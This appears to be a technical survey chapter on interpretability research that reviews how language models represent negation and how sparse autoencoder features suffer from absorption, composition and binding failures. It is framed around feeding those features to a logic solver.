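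### Wrong answers from models that register "not"

A model with near-random accuracy on negated prompts may still process negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and the same prompt with "can". For each pair, it compared the model's scores for two candidate answers, one correct for each prompt. The models scored the correct answer higher on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts, but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. They often continued "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

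Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, the negation shifted the scores towards the correct answer. The shift was often too small to change which answer scored highest. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens. They argue that attention in the later layers promotes words associated with the topic regardless of the "not". When they disabled attention from a well-chosen layer onwards, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. GPT-2 Small may therefore also contain more information about negation than is apparent from its answers.

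A model could process "not Y" by suppressing words related to Y, or by constructing a representation of the alternatives to Y. Zhou and colleagues looked for both in Llama and Mistral-7B using the logit lens, a technique that multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to see which words it makes more or less likely. In over 80% of the examples, attention in the middle layers promoted at least one word related to "not Y", such as "solid" for "not gas" or "America" for "not in Asia". They found suppression of words related to Y in over 30% of the examples. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3, found that the models first combine negation with information about the relation in question, such as where something is located, rather than only flipping the answer at the end.

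These alternatives help predict the next word, but they are a poor substitute for logical negation. Something that is not a gas may be a liquid, and a country not in Asia may be in Africa, so a solver that took "solid" or "America" as a fact would conclude more than the text allows.

SAE features captured only part of this process. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 Llama features for each of roughly 20 prompts. For eight of the prompts, they found a total of 13 interpretable features that promoted the right alternatives. In the prompt about operating systems that are not open source, for example, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". For the other prompts, either the features made no sense or the SAE's reconstruction error accounted for the effect. By contrast, a linear classifier on the raw activations could detect almost perfectly, by layer 4, whether the phrase Y had been negated.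 At least for sentences of this simple form, such a classifier could supply the denial signal that the door example lacks.

### Adding and removing "not" in translation

The clearest evidence that a single SAE feature can control negation comes from translation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) built pairs of one-clause sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on the negated verb than on the same verb without negation. After testing the top candidates on English sentences, they kept one feature for each of three models and steered with it during translation. A trial counted as a success only if the translation gained or lost its negation, kept the rest of its content, was fluent enough, and was in the right language.

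In Gemma-3-4B, adding the feature's direction negated 91% to 97% of the translations, depending on the source language (English, Vietnamese, French or Chinese). Subtracting it removed the negation in 91% to 96% of them. The method was less reliable in Llama-3.1-8B, where adding negation worked 72% to 90% of the time and removing it worked 57% to 92% of the time. The same features worked on four other languages and on longer, more natural sentences, though adding negation to the longer ones remained difficult in Llama.

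This is strong evidence that the directions can control whether a translation is negated, but weaker evidence that the models normally depend on these features, because the researchers subtracted the same vector from every token of the source sentence, including tokens where the feature was inactive. An ablation would remove only what the feature contributed.

The features also fire on different words, which matters to a solver. Gemma's fires mainly on the negation marker, such as "not" in English or "pas" in French, while Llama's fires on the words in the negated context. A program could combine a feature like Llama's with the feature for red: if both are active on the token "red", it records that the door is not red. That would correctly separate "red but not heavy" from "heavy but not red", provided that the negation feature stays inactive on the property the sentence asserts. The one-clause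 sentences don't test this, because none of them contains both a negated property and an asserted one.

Nguyen and colleagues studied only explicit markers such as "not", and left "un-", "fail" and "lack" to later work. Translation also requires less than deduction. To translate "The door is not red", a model has to keep the "not" in the other language, but it doesn't have to draw a conclusion from it, such as that the door is unlocked.

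### Does the reconstruction preserve the model's predictions?

Searching for individual features doesn't reveal what the SAE as a whole may have lost. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measure that loss by replacing a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and running the later layers on it as usual. If this patched model, which they call a proxy, predicts the next word as well as the original, the SAE has kept what the later layers need for those predictions.

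They turn the comparison into a certificate, an upper limit on the original model's average loss R(M), calculated by way of the SAE:

R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη

Here h is a proxy that may use only the features seen on a separate set of calibration texts, and R(h) is its average loss. ε is the average gap in loss between the original model and the proxy without that restriction. η is the probability that a new text needs a feature missing from the calibration set, and Δ is the most that such a failure could add to the loss. Because these quantities can only be estimated from samples, the paper adds margins that shrink as the number of texts grows.

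The certificate counts as informative if the limit is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. This is an easy standard to meet, since the original model's loss is 5.29 bits. The table gives the results for Llama at three layers. KL divergence measures how far the proxy's predictions are from the original's, and is zero when they are identical. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense on which the original model scores 63%.

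| Measure | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy's loss, in bits | 12.1 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| KL divergence, in bits | 7.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Same most likely next token as the original | 15% | 47% | 67% |
| Lowest limit with unlimited test data, in bits | 19.3 | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| Proxy's HellaSwag accuracy | 31% | 54% | 58% |

Layer 12 can't pass, no matter how many texts are used. Layer 24 passes, but its proxy's most likely next token still differs from the original's more than half the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that errors at early layers start out larger and that later layers amplify them more. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small, so the pattern may not hold in other models.

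Some of the damage may come from keeping only 64 features per token, when the Llama SAE normally keeps 192. At layer 30, keeping 128 cut the number of texts needed for an informative certificate from about 5,000 to about 1,000.

Average loss over ordinary web text is also a weak test of whether an SAE preserves negation. Suppose a "not" affects the prediction at one token in a hundred, and the SAE adds 5 bits of loss at each of those tokens by dropping it. The average loss would rise by only 0.05 bits, which would barely change the certificate even though the SAE had lost every negation.

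### "Silent" in the violinist prompt

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tried two short deductions. In one, the premises are that every violinist is a musician, that no musician is completely silent on stage, and that Mira is a violinist. The prompt ends with "Therefore, Mira is not completely", and the model has to supply the next word, "silent".

With the reconstruction at layer 12, the proxy predicts an exclamation mark instead, and its KL divergence from the original is 8.12. The logit lens turns the strongest features into unreadable fragments such as "isses". At layer 24, the proxy predicts "silent" and the divergence falls to 0.01. One of its three strongest features yields "silent, silence, quiet". Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal describe such features as verbalising "the required logical completions".

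The feature corresponds to the topic of the conclusion, but the conclusion is that Mira is *not* completely silent, and the prompt already contains the "not". The model could also finish the sentence by copying "completely silent" from the second premise. If the premise were that every musician is completely silent, and the prompt ended with "Therefore, Mira is completely", the next word would still be "silent". We would expect the same feature to appear, even though the conclusion would be the opposite. A better test would end both prompts at "Therefore, Mira is" and check whether the features distinguish the one that should continue with "not".

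The other deduction concerns a tray of enzymes. All of them are proteins, no protein in the tray is insoluble, and catalase is one of the enzymes. The expected next token is "insol", the beginning of "insoluble". At layer 24 the proxy is still wrong, predicting "a", though its divergence has dropped from 7.61 at layer 12 to 1.47. One of the top features yields "sol, dissolve, soluble". This feature could represent the conclusion that catalase is soluble, or only the general topic of dissolving, which would yield the same words. A topic feature might fire just as strongly if the premise were that every protein in the tray is insoluble.

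Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate is about predictions, and they present the two prompts as a qualitative case study. They don't claim to have shown what individual features mean.

### Contradictions and paradoxes

A reasoner also has to notice when a text both asserts and denies the same thing. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) compares statements such as "the object is entirely red and not red at the same time" and "the object is red on one side and not red on the other". Both contain "red" and "not red", but only the first is contradictory.

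Lee started from 17 cases, including square circles and the sentence "This sentence is false". Each case has an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control on the same topic, which makes 85 prompts. Gemma 3 4B had to label each prompt as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined (a real puzzle that isn't contradictory in itself). A false statement can be coherent, so a solver couldn't use even a perfect contradiction detector to find out whether the door is red.

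The model gave the expected label 55% of the time. It labelled 58 of the 85 prompts as paradoxes, including half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. A linear probe on its activations did better at separating coherent prompts from the rest, with a balanced accuracy of 79% at layer 18. Lee kept all five versions of a case together when splitting the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a reworded training example. A classifier given only the prompt's length reached 54%, and classifiers based on short sequences of words or letters reached at most 52%. Lee also shuffled the labels within each case to estimate how often such a peak would arise by chance. The result remained significant after correction for the number of layers tested (P = 0.018).

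The SAE results are much weaker. Lee used an SAE at layer 12 and picked the two features that stood out most for each label. The two for contradictions were active on nearly every prompt and differed only in strength, so a program that treated any activity as "true" would report contradictions for almost all of them. One feature for paradoxes fired on no other kind of prompt, but it fired on only three of the paradoxes (9%), which could all be versions of a single case.

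Lee used the same 85 prompts to choose these features and to show their behaviour, and describes them only as candidates. Several also tracked the overall size of the activation, which may explain some of the differences in strength. The probe may have learned some difference in how Lee wrote the controls, because all the coherent prompts are controls and none of the others are. The study covers one small model, one prompt template and one SAE layer, and it includes no interventions. Lee suggests follow-up work with balanced pairs of prompts, artificial worlds whose rules appear in the prompt, and edits to the candidate features to see whether the model's judgments change.

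## General and specific concepts: does the feature for a class stay on for its members?

A solver can apply a rule about musicians to Mira the violinist only if the "musician" feature stays active alongside the "violinist" feature, but in absorption the "musician" feature turns off.

SAE training encourages the feature for a class to stay off when a more specific feature is active, because it rewards the SAE for keeping few features active. If the direction of a "violinist" feature also includes what the model stores about musicians, that feature is enough for a text about a violinist, and the "musician" feature can stay off without making the reconstruction worse.

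### Why one active feature costs less than two

Suppose a model stores "musician" in the direction (1, 0) and "violinist" in the direction (0, 1). Since every violinist is a musician, "violinist" never occurs without "musician". A text about a drummer gives the activation (1, 0), and a text about a violinist gives (1, 1).

We can compare two SAEs on these texts. The first has a separate direction for each concept. The second keeps (1, 0) for "musician" but gives its "violinist" feature the direction (0.71, 0.71), which combines both concepts. The penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the feature values.

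| SAE | Text | "Musician" value | "Violinist" value | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | Drummer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Separate directions | Violinist | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Combined direction | Drummer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Combined direction | Violinist | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.14 |

Both SAEs reconstruct both texts perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty on the violinist text, so training favours it. Its encoder computes the "musician" value by subtracting the second number of the activation from the first, which gives 1 for the drummer and 0 for the violinist. The feature therefore represents "musician and not violinist", although anyone looking at the texts that activate it would probably label it "musician".

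Training favors combining the directions even more strongly in a Top-K SAE that keeps one feature per text, because the SAE would have to drop one of the violinist's two concepts if their directions were separate.

Absorption can also be partial. If a text mentions the violin only in passing and gives the activation (1, 0.5), the second SAE's "musician" value falls to 0.5. A program with a threshold of 0.8 would miss the musician even though the feature is active.

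A hand-written rule that violinists are musicians can fix this example, because forward chaining then adds "musician" as soon as the solver receives "violinist". Without that rule, the solver can't apply its other rules about musicians to Mira.

### The missing S in "short"

Absorption is hard to measure with professions, because nobody knows exactly which activations should contain "musician". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the problem and studied it with spelling instead. The word "short" always starts with S, just as a violinist is always a musician, but anyone can check the spelling.

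Chanin and colleagues began with artificial data containing four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that one rare concept, present in 5% of inputs, appeared only alongside a common one, present in 25%. The SAE learned the combined solution from the table above, while the features for the other two concepts stayed correct. They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

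For a real model, they used Gemma-2-2B. Their prompts list examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and end with a new word, whose first letter the model has to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

One feature at layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it catches.) But it didn't fire on "short", and a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped with the probe's direction for S only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

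Two ablations showed that the model used the S component of the "short" feature. Removing the whole feature lowered the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component from the feature's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. Ablating only the main S feature would not have revealed this, since that feature was already at zero.

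A broad concept can also split into several features without causing this problem. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lower-case L and another for words that start with a capital L. A program can recover "starts with L" by checking whether either feature is active. Absorption is harder to correct because the exceptions are unpredictable. Seeing the S feature fire on dozens of S words would give someone no reason to expect it to fail on "short".

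Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main features don't activate at all and a single other feature dominates. None of the SAEs matched the linear probes at identifying first letters.

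### Absorption rates and the trade-off with sparsity

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated the first-letter task in June 2026 with 36 SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Half were ReLU SAEs and half were Top-K SAEs. Each type came in three sizes (roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features), with six sparsity levels per size.

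A token counts as absorbed if the probe identifies its first letter correctly, none of the letter's own features fires, and another active feature represents the letter instead. That feature's direction must have a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe's direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), and the feature must supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified tokens that meet these conditions.

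The Top-K SAEs with 65,000 features had average absorption rates of 22% to 32% when they kept 20 to 40 features per token. No Top-K SAE that kept 160 or more had a rate above 2.4%. The ReLU SAEs' rates never exceeded 7.8%, but a low rate doesn't always mean that a letter's own features stay on for its tokens. In the sparsest ReLU SAEs, those features fired on only 9% to 70% of the letter's tokens, and no other feature replaced them on the rest.

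Keeping more features active almost eliminates absorption but creates a different problem. The table gives averages over the 26 letters for each letter's main feature in the Top-K SAEs with 65,000 features. A "specific feature" is any other feature for which at least half of the tokens it activates on start with that letter.

| Measure | 40 features per token | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter feature fires when a specific feature fires | 41% | 91% | 99% |
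| Precision of the letter feature | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| F1 of the letter feature | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Number of letters for which it fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

With 640 features per token, the S feature would almost always fire on "short", but it would also fire on most words that start with any of several other letters. Even at the middle setting, which has the best F1, 58% of the feature's activations are false positives.

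The choice of how sparse to make an SAE is a choice between two kinds of error in inference. A very sparse SAE leaves out true premises, so the solver can't reach some conclusions that it should. A less sparse one adds false premises, and forward chaining carries them into every later step. False premises may be worse for a solver that treats missing facts as unknown, because that solver just returns "uncertain" when a premise it needs is missing.

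In the Top-K SAEs, the encoder often detects the letter, but the Top-K rule then discards the letter's feature. With 20 features per token, the letter feature's score before the cut was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a specific feature fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. Keeping a few more features wouldn't help much, because at 80 features per token and above, the letter feature's median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900. A solver could use the scores before the cut, but it would need another way to separate real detections from the many other positive scores.

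### Absorbing features are not always members of the class

Adding a rule from each absorbing feature to the general concept, as the violinist example suggests, may fail because an absorbing feature can also fire on tokens outside the concept. Zhang and colleagues found such a feature in their Top-K SAE with 4,000 features and 40 active per token. The main S feature missed 682 test tokens that start with S, and a single other feature absorbed 306 of these. That feature fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a word, including "isStatic" and "RestController". Only 56% of its tokens start with S, so a rule from it to "starts with S" would be wrong 44% of the time.

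None of the 7,067 absorbing features identified had even 70% of its tokens inside the set that activates the letter's main feature, and about half of their tokens didn't start with the letter. In the SAE with 65,000 features and 40 active per token, each letter had about 79 absorbing features on average, so someone would have to find and check dozens of exceptions for a single concept.

Spelling may be a special case, so Zhang and colleagues also tried lists of words grouped by meaning, such as weekdays and months, which both belong to the broader concept of time. For each concept, they took the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. They then checked, for example, whether at least 70% of the tokens that activate the "weekdays" feature also activate the "time" feature. This was true for only 12% of the pairs of a list and its broader concept. In 60% of the pairs,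 neither feature fired on most of the other's tokens. The same was true for only 13% of random subsets of the same size, so the method itself doesn't explain the result.

Some features do form sensible hierarchies. When Zhang and colleagues started from the SAE instead of from human categories, they found features for Reuters and CNN that fired on subsets of the tokens where a news media feature fired. Of 40 pairs in which the broader feature fired on fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% passed a test of whether the narrower concept was a kind of the broader one. But for 87% of the narrower features, the only broader feature fired on more than 10% of all tokens. A program could use the reliable pairs to suggest rules, but it might not find the rule a particular problem needs.

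### Conjunctions and composed features

A rule about green circles needs a feature for "green" and a feature for "circle". The penalty on active features discourages this split too, since it is again 1.41 units for a single "green circle" feature, compared with 2 for two separate features.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether SAEs take this shortcut. They had combinations of colour and shape in mind, but used artificial data. Each input contained one concept from each of two pairs, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed these inputs into two numbers, and the SAEs learned to reconstruct those numbers.

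The SAEs mostly learned the combinations instead of the four concepts. Changing the learning rate or the strength of the penalty didn't reliably fix this, nor did an extra penalty on features that point in similar directions. Anders and colleagues then gave the SAEs data in which 75% of the inputs had only one concept. More of the SAEs learned the separate concepts, but others still mostly learned the combinations.

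Having only two sets of two concepts unusually favours composed features, because there are just four combinations and four concepts. With ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE would need 100 features to represent every combination, but only 20 to represent the colours and shapes separately. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the separate concepts when the sets are large, but leave open what happens when two particular concepts nearly always occur together.

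A solver could still use a "green circle" feature if someone recognised it and wrote rules saying that it implies "green" and "circle". Such rules wouldn't help with a combination that has no feature, for example because it never occurred in training.

Reading a conjunction from two separate features is also difficult, because the tokens on which both fire may not fit both labels. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of features in Gemma-2-2B that fired together much more often than chance. A language model could describe the shared tokens well for 37 of the pairs. For 14 of those, the shared tokens matched the obvious conjunction of the two labels. For example, a feature for ancient peoples and places and a feature for words meaning "old" overlapped on words about ancient times. For seven, the combination was unexpected. A feature for forms of "add" and a feature for verbs of arranging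 and sorting overlapped on verbs that include "insert", "remove" and "delete". A solver that joined those two labels with "and" would misread "delete", which is neither a form of "add" nor a verb of arranging or sorting.

### Losing features by adding an adjective

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. An object described as a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should ideally activate the features for "shovel" plus some for "yellow".

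*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, August 2026) first tested this on artificial activations built from 70 known concepts. When an SAE was wide enough, the set of features it activated for two concepts together was nearly the same as the union of the sets it activated for each concept alone.

They then turned to real models and built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives, such as words for colour, size or condition. Every phrase went into the same short sentence, "This is a yellow shovel." They recorded the active features only at the noun's tokens, where the model has already read the adjectives. If F₀ is the set of features active for the noun alone and Fₖ the set with k adjectives, the loss is:

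lost share = (number of features in F₀ but not in Fₖ) / (number of features in F₀)

If "shovel" alone activates 50 features and 30 of them remain active in "yellow shovel", the lost share is 40%. Bolik and colleagues typically measured a loss between 20% and 60%. It grew as they added adjectives, and was often larger in later layers. Their main figures come from an SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, but they found similar trends in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

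The lost share counts every feature equally, so it doesn't show whether the features that mean "shovel" are among the missing ones. Some of the missing features may respond to grammar or to the preceding word, and losing those would be harmless. Bolik and colleagues found that automatic explanations scored slightly lower for the lost features than for those that stayed active, which is weak evidence that many of the lost features have no simple label. A solver that relied on one well-tested "shovel" feature might do better than the overall loss suggests.

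In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been detectable at the same phrase in earlier layers, usually on the noun itself. By the layer where they disappeared, about 80% of these had encoder scores near zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. They seem to have faded, and a solver that reads several layers could recover some of them.

Absorption could explain part of the loss if "yellow shovel" activated a more specific feature in place of the general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of the loss, because SAEs designed to reduce it had broadly similar losses. They also note that no Top-K SAE can pass this test, since any new feature for "yellow" has to displace one that was active for "shovel".

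### Matryoshka SAEs

The SAEs designed to reduce absorption are Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, they consist of several nested dictionaries trained together. The smallest might contain the first 1,000 features, the next the first 4,000, and the last all of them. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives the reconstruction from the first m features, which in the notation used earlier is:

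x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = D₁…ₘ z₁…ₘ + b

The training loss includes the squared error ‖x − x̂⁽ᵐ⁾‖² for every size m, not only for the full dictionary.

The violinist example shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only "musician", with the direction (1, 0), and the larger one adds "violinist". If the "musician" feature is off for a violinist, the smallest dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If the feature is on, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty by 0.06, but it now raises the reconstruction error by 1.

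This protection depends on "musician" belonging to a smaller dictionary than "violinist". If both are in the smallest one, absorption adds no more to the loss than it does in an ordinary SAE. Training also favours distorted general features in the smallest dictionary. If one musician in five is a violinist, the single direction that best reconstructs the activations for violinists and other musicians is tilted about 13 degrees from "musician" towards "violinist".

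The reported evidence is favourable but mixed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs tend to do best or nearly best at classification with a few features, at removing a chosen concept and at removing spurious correlations. Their performance also holds up or improves as the dictionary grows, whereas in ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary makes absorption worse. But the same paper notes that they don't reliably learn the same useful features when researchers retrain them or change the sparsity. A rule written for one SAE's "musician" feature might therefore have no matching feature in the next. Another reason for caution is that the adjective experiment found no clear advantage in keeping a noun's features active.

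### PolySAE

The other remedy, for conjunctions, is to let the decoder multiply feature values as well as add feature directions, as *PolySAE* (2026) does. An ordinary decoder can only add, so if the model stores something about a combination beyond the sum of its parts, the SAE has to give it its own feature or leave it out. For example, the meaning of the name "Starbucks" isn't the sum of "star" and "coffee".

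In simplified notation, the decoder computes:

x̂ = b + C₁y + λ₂C₂y² + λ₃C₃y³, where y = Uᵀz

The matrix U compresses the long list of feature values z into a much shorter list y. The powers apply to each number in y separately, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ turn the results into directions. The coefficients λ₂ and λ₃ set the strength of the extra terms. When both are zero, the formula is an ordinary linear decoder.

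The squared term can represent a conjunction. If one number in y equals 0.6 times the "star" value s plus 0.8 times the "coffee" value c, its square is 0.36s² + 0.96sc + 0.64c². The middle term is zero unless both features are active, so the decoder can use it to add what is specific to the combination. A separate term for every pair among 16,000 features would require about 128 million terms, but because of the compression, PolySAE adds only about 3% to the number of parameters.

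PolySAE's presentation at ICML 2026 reports results from four language models. In one example, features for "stock", "market" and the ending "-ing" combine to represent financial investing. The developers also used such combinations to steer the models' output. These results support the claim that multiplying features captures combinations that a purely additive decoder handles badly. They don't directly address absorption, because the extra terms are in the decoder, and a solver would still need the encoder to activate the "musician" feature for a violinist.

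These results for Matryoshka SAEs and PolySAE cover classification, concept removal, word meaning and steering, but not logical inference. A direct test could run the ActivationReasoning solver with the same rules on different SAEs. The text would mention a violinist, the rule would apply to musicians, and the solver would have no rule that violinists are musicians.

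## Who has which property: tests of relational binding

Given the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London", an SAE with good features might produce the list Alice, Bob, Paris, London and "lives in". Swapping the two cities would leave the list unchanged, so it doesn't show who lives where.

A solver needs to know who has which property to apply any rule that contains a variable, such as "if x lives in Paris, then x votes in France". It has to put the same person in for x in both halves of the rule, and the list doesn't show whether that person is Alice or Bob. The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of people. If eight people each live in a different one of eight cities, the list fits 40,320 arrangements (8 × 7 × ... × 1). The PrOntoQA puzzles avoid this problem because each question concerns a single individual, such as Alex.

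A program could record the token at which each feature fires and pair each city with the last name before it. This works for "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London", but for "Paris is home to Alice and London to Bob" the program would wrongly place Alice in London. It would be more reliable to find out how the model itself represents who lives where, and then check whether SAE features capture it.

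### Echo features and dark matter

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey the ways a network might store relationships and ask what each would do to a search for features. They begin with the limits of addition. If a network represents a scene by adding a vector for "duck" to a vector for "capybara", a duck perched on a capybara looks the same as a capybara perched on a duck. One remedy is to transform each vector according to its role before adding:

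r = Ax + By

Here x is the animal on top, y is the animal below, and A and B are two fixed matrices. Suppose "duck" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "capybara" is (0, 1, 0, 0). A leaves a vector unchanged, and B moves a vector's first two numbers to the last two places.

| Scene | Plain sum | Sum with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on capybara | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Capybara on duck | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

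An SAE trained on many scenes of the second kind would probably learn two features for each animal, one for when it is on top and one for when it is below. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo features" and call the risk of producing them "feature multiplicity". Multiplicity makes the list of features longer, and it can also produce features that predict a behavior without giving much control over it. For example, a layer might add information about the previous token to the current one. A feature for "the previous token was toxic" may then predict toxic output well, but subtracting it will have little effect if the next word depends mainly on the current token.

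Echo features could be useful to a logic program because they distinguish "duck on top" from "duck below", which a plain list does not. But someone has to notice the difference, and an automatic description based on sample texts could easily label both features "duck".

The opposite risk is that a search for concepts misses relational information, which Wattenberg and Viégas call dark matter. A network might give every pair of concepts its own direction. With 16,000 concepts, there are 256 million possible pairs, most of them too rare for an SAE to learn. Or the network might mark which items belong together by attaching one arbitrary tag to both Alice and Paris and another to both Bob and London. These tags could differ from one text to the next, and no concept would describe them.

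Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural. They ask for experiments on small models that learn to combine concepts, and several groups have since run such experiments.

### How a small transformer stores a fact

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, presented at ICML 2026, reports one of these experiments. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a separate write-up by one of its authors, gives more detail.

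Each prompt contains five to eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation and a value, as in "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob lives-in London,". The prompt ends with a query such as "lives-in Alice ?", and the model has to supply "Paris". The query reverses the order of entity and relation, which makes it harder for the model to succeed by continuing a sequence it has already seen. The model is a transformer with two layers of two attention heads each and no other processing layers. After training on 16 million examples, it answered every test prompt correctly.

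The model assembles each fact at the comma that follows it. In the first layer, one attention head writes an address there identifying the entity and the relation ("Alice, lives-in"), and the other head writes the value ("Paris"). Linear probes showed which head writes which part. Guessing among the 100 possible values would be right 1% of the time.

| What the probe reads | Source of the activations | Accuracy |
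|---|---|---|
| Value, at the comma | Before the first layer | 1.1% |
| Value, at the comma | Address head | 0% |
| Value, at the comma | Value head | 100% |
| Entity and relation together, at the comma | Address head | 100% |
| Queried entity, at the question mark | Address head | 100% |
| Queried relation, at the question mark | Address head | 100% |

The model could have memorised a separate address for each of the 1,000 combinations of entity and relation. To find out, the researchers averaged the address vectors for each combination and tried to predict these averages from a sum:

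address(e, r) ≈ μ + uₑ + vᵣ

The vector μ is the same for all addresses, uₑ depends only on the entity, and vᵣ depends only on the relation. Their sum accounts for 99.8% of the variance among the addresses. "Alice" therefore contributes nearly the same vector to "Alice lives in" as to "Alice works in".

Adding the vectors creates no ambiguity here because each address describes only one fact. Alice's vector and Bob's go to different commas, so the model doesn't have to separate them, and an entity can't be mistaken for a relation. Storing each value at the same comma as its address binds the two.

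In the second layer, two attention heads take the dot product of the query's address with the address at each comma and copy the value from the best match. A simplified version would give one point for the right entity and one for the right relation. For the query about where Alice lives, "Alice lives in Paris" would get two points, "Alice works in Rome" and "Bob lives in London" one each, and "Bob works in Rome" none. In the real model, both heads scored the correct comma highest in every test prompt, on average by more than 100 over the highest-scoring wrong comma.

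Probes can't show that the model uses the addresses, so the researchers also edited the addresses. When they copied the address matching the query onto the comma of a different fact, the model did not clearly favour either fact's value. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's value. Its average preference went from 24.46 for the right value to 24.49 for the other.

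### What the SAEs recovered

The researchers then trained two SAEs, each with 1,024 features and about eight active at a time, on activations at the commas. One used activations from the address head, where the address is still separate from the value, and the other used activations from the residual stream after the first layer, where the two are mixed. Both reconstructed more than 99% of the variance, and according to the ICML abstract, the model keeps its full accuracy when it runs on reconstructions.

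For each entity, relation, value and address, the researchers looked for the single feature that identified it best, as measured by F1. The table gives the averages.

| Target | Source of the activations | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Address head | 0.778 |
| Value | Residual stream | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream | 0.195 |

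A program that read single features from the residual stream would usually detect that someone lives or works in Paris, but would have trouble identifying the person. A linear probe on the same activations identifies the full address every time.

The score of 0.195 is hard to interpret, though it looks like the worst failure. Because the address is a sum, even an ideal SAE would have separate features for entities and relations and none for the pair. Suppose the 1,000 addresses combine 100 entities with 10 relations, all equally common. A perfect "Alice" feature would fire on all ten of Alice's addresses, so as a detector of "Alice, lives-in" it would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, which gives an F1 of 0.18. A score near 0.195 is therefore compatible with separate entity and relation features that a program could join with "and".

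The entity and relation scores at the address head are better evidence of a problem, because ideal features would score 1 on both. Joining two features with F1 scores of 0.585 and 0.778 would also produce many wrong facts.

### How perfect probes and weak features can coexist

Unlike a probe, an SAE learns without labels, so it may divide the entities among its features in a way no person would choose. The following invented example has three people and three features.

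| Person | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 1 + feature 2 − feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three features together identify everyone, and the weighted sum in the last column picks out Alice perfectly. No single feature picks out only Alice, because each one fires for two people. If the three people are equally common, the best F1 a single feature can reach for Alice is 0.67.

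The same thing can happen with any number of features. Applied to an SAE's reconstruction, a linear probe with weights w becomes a weighted sum of the feature values:

w · x̂ = w · b + Σ zᵢ (w · dᵢ)

A sufficiently accurate reconstruction preserves the information the probe uses, but the SAE may spread that information over many features. The SAEs in this experiment could use about eight features for an address with only two varying parts, and a Top-K loss doesn't reward them for using fewer. This may partly explain the low scores.

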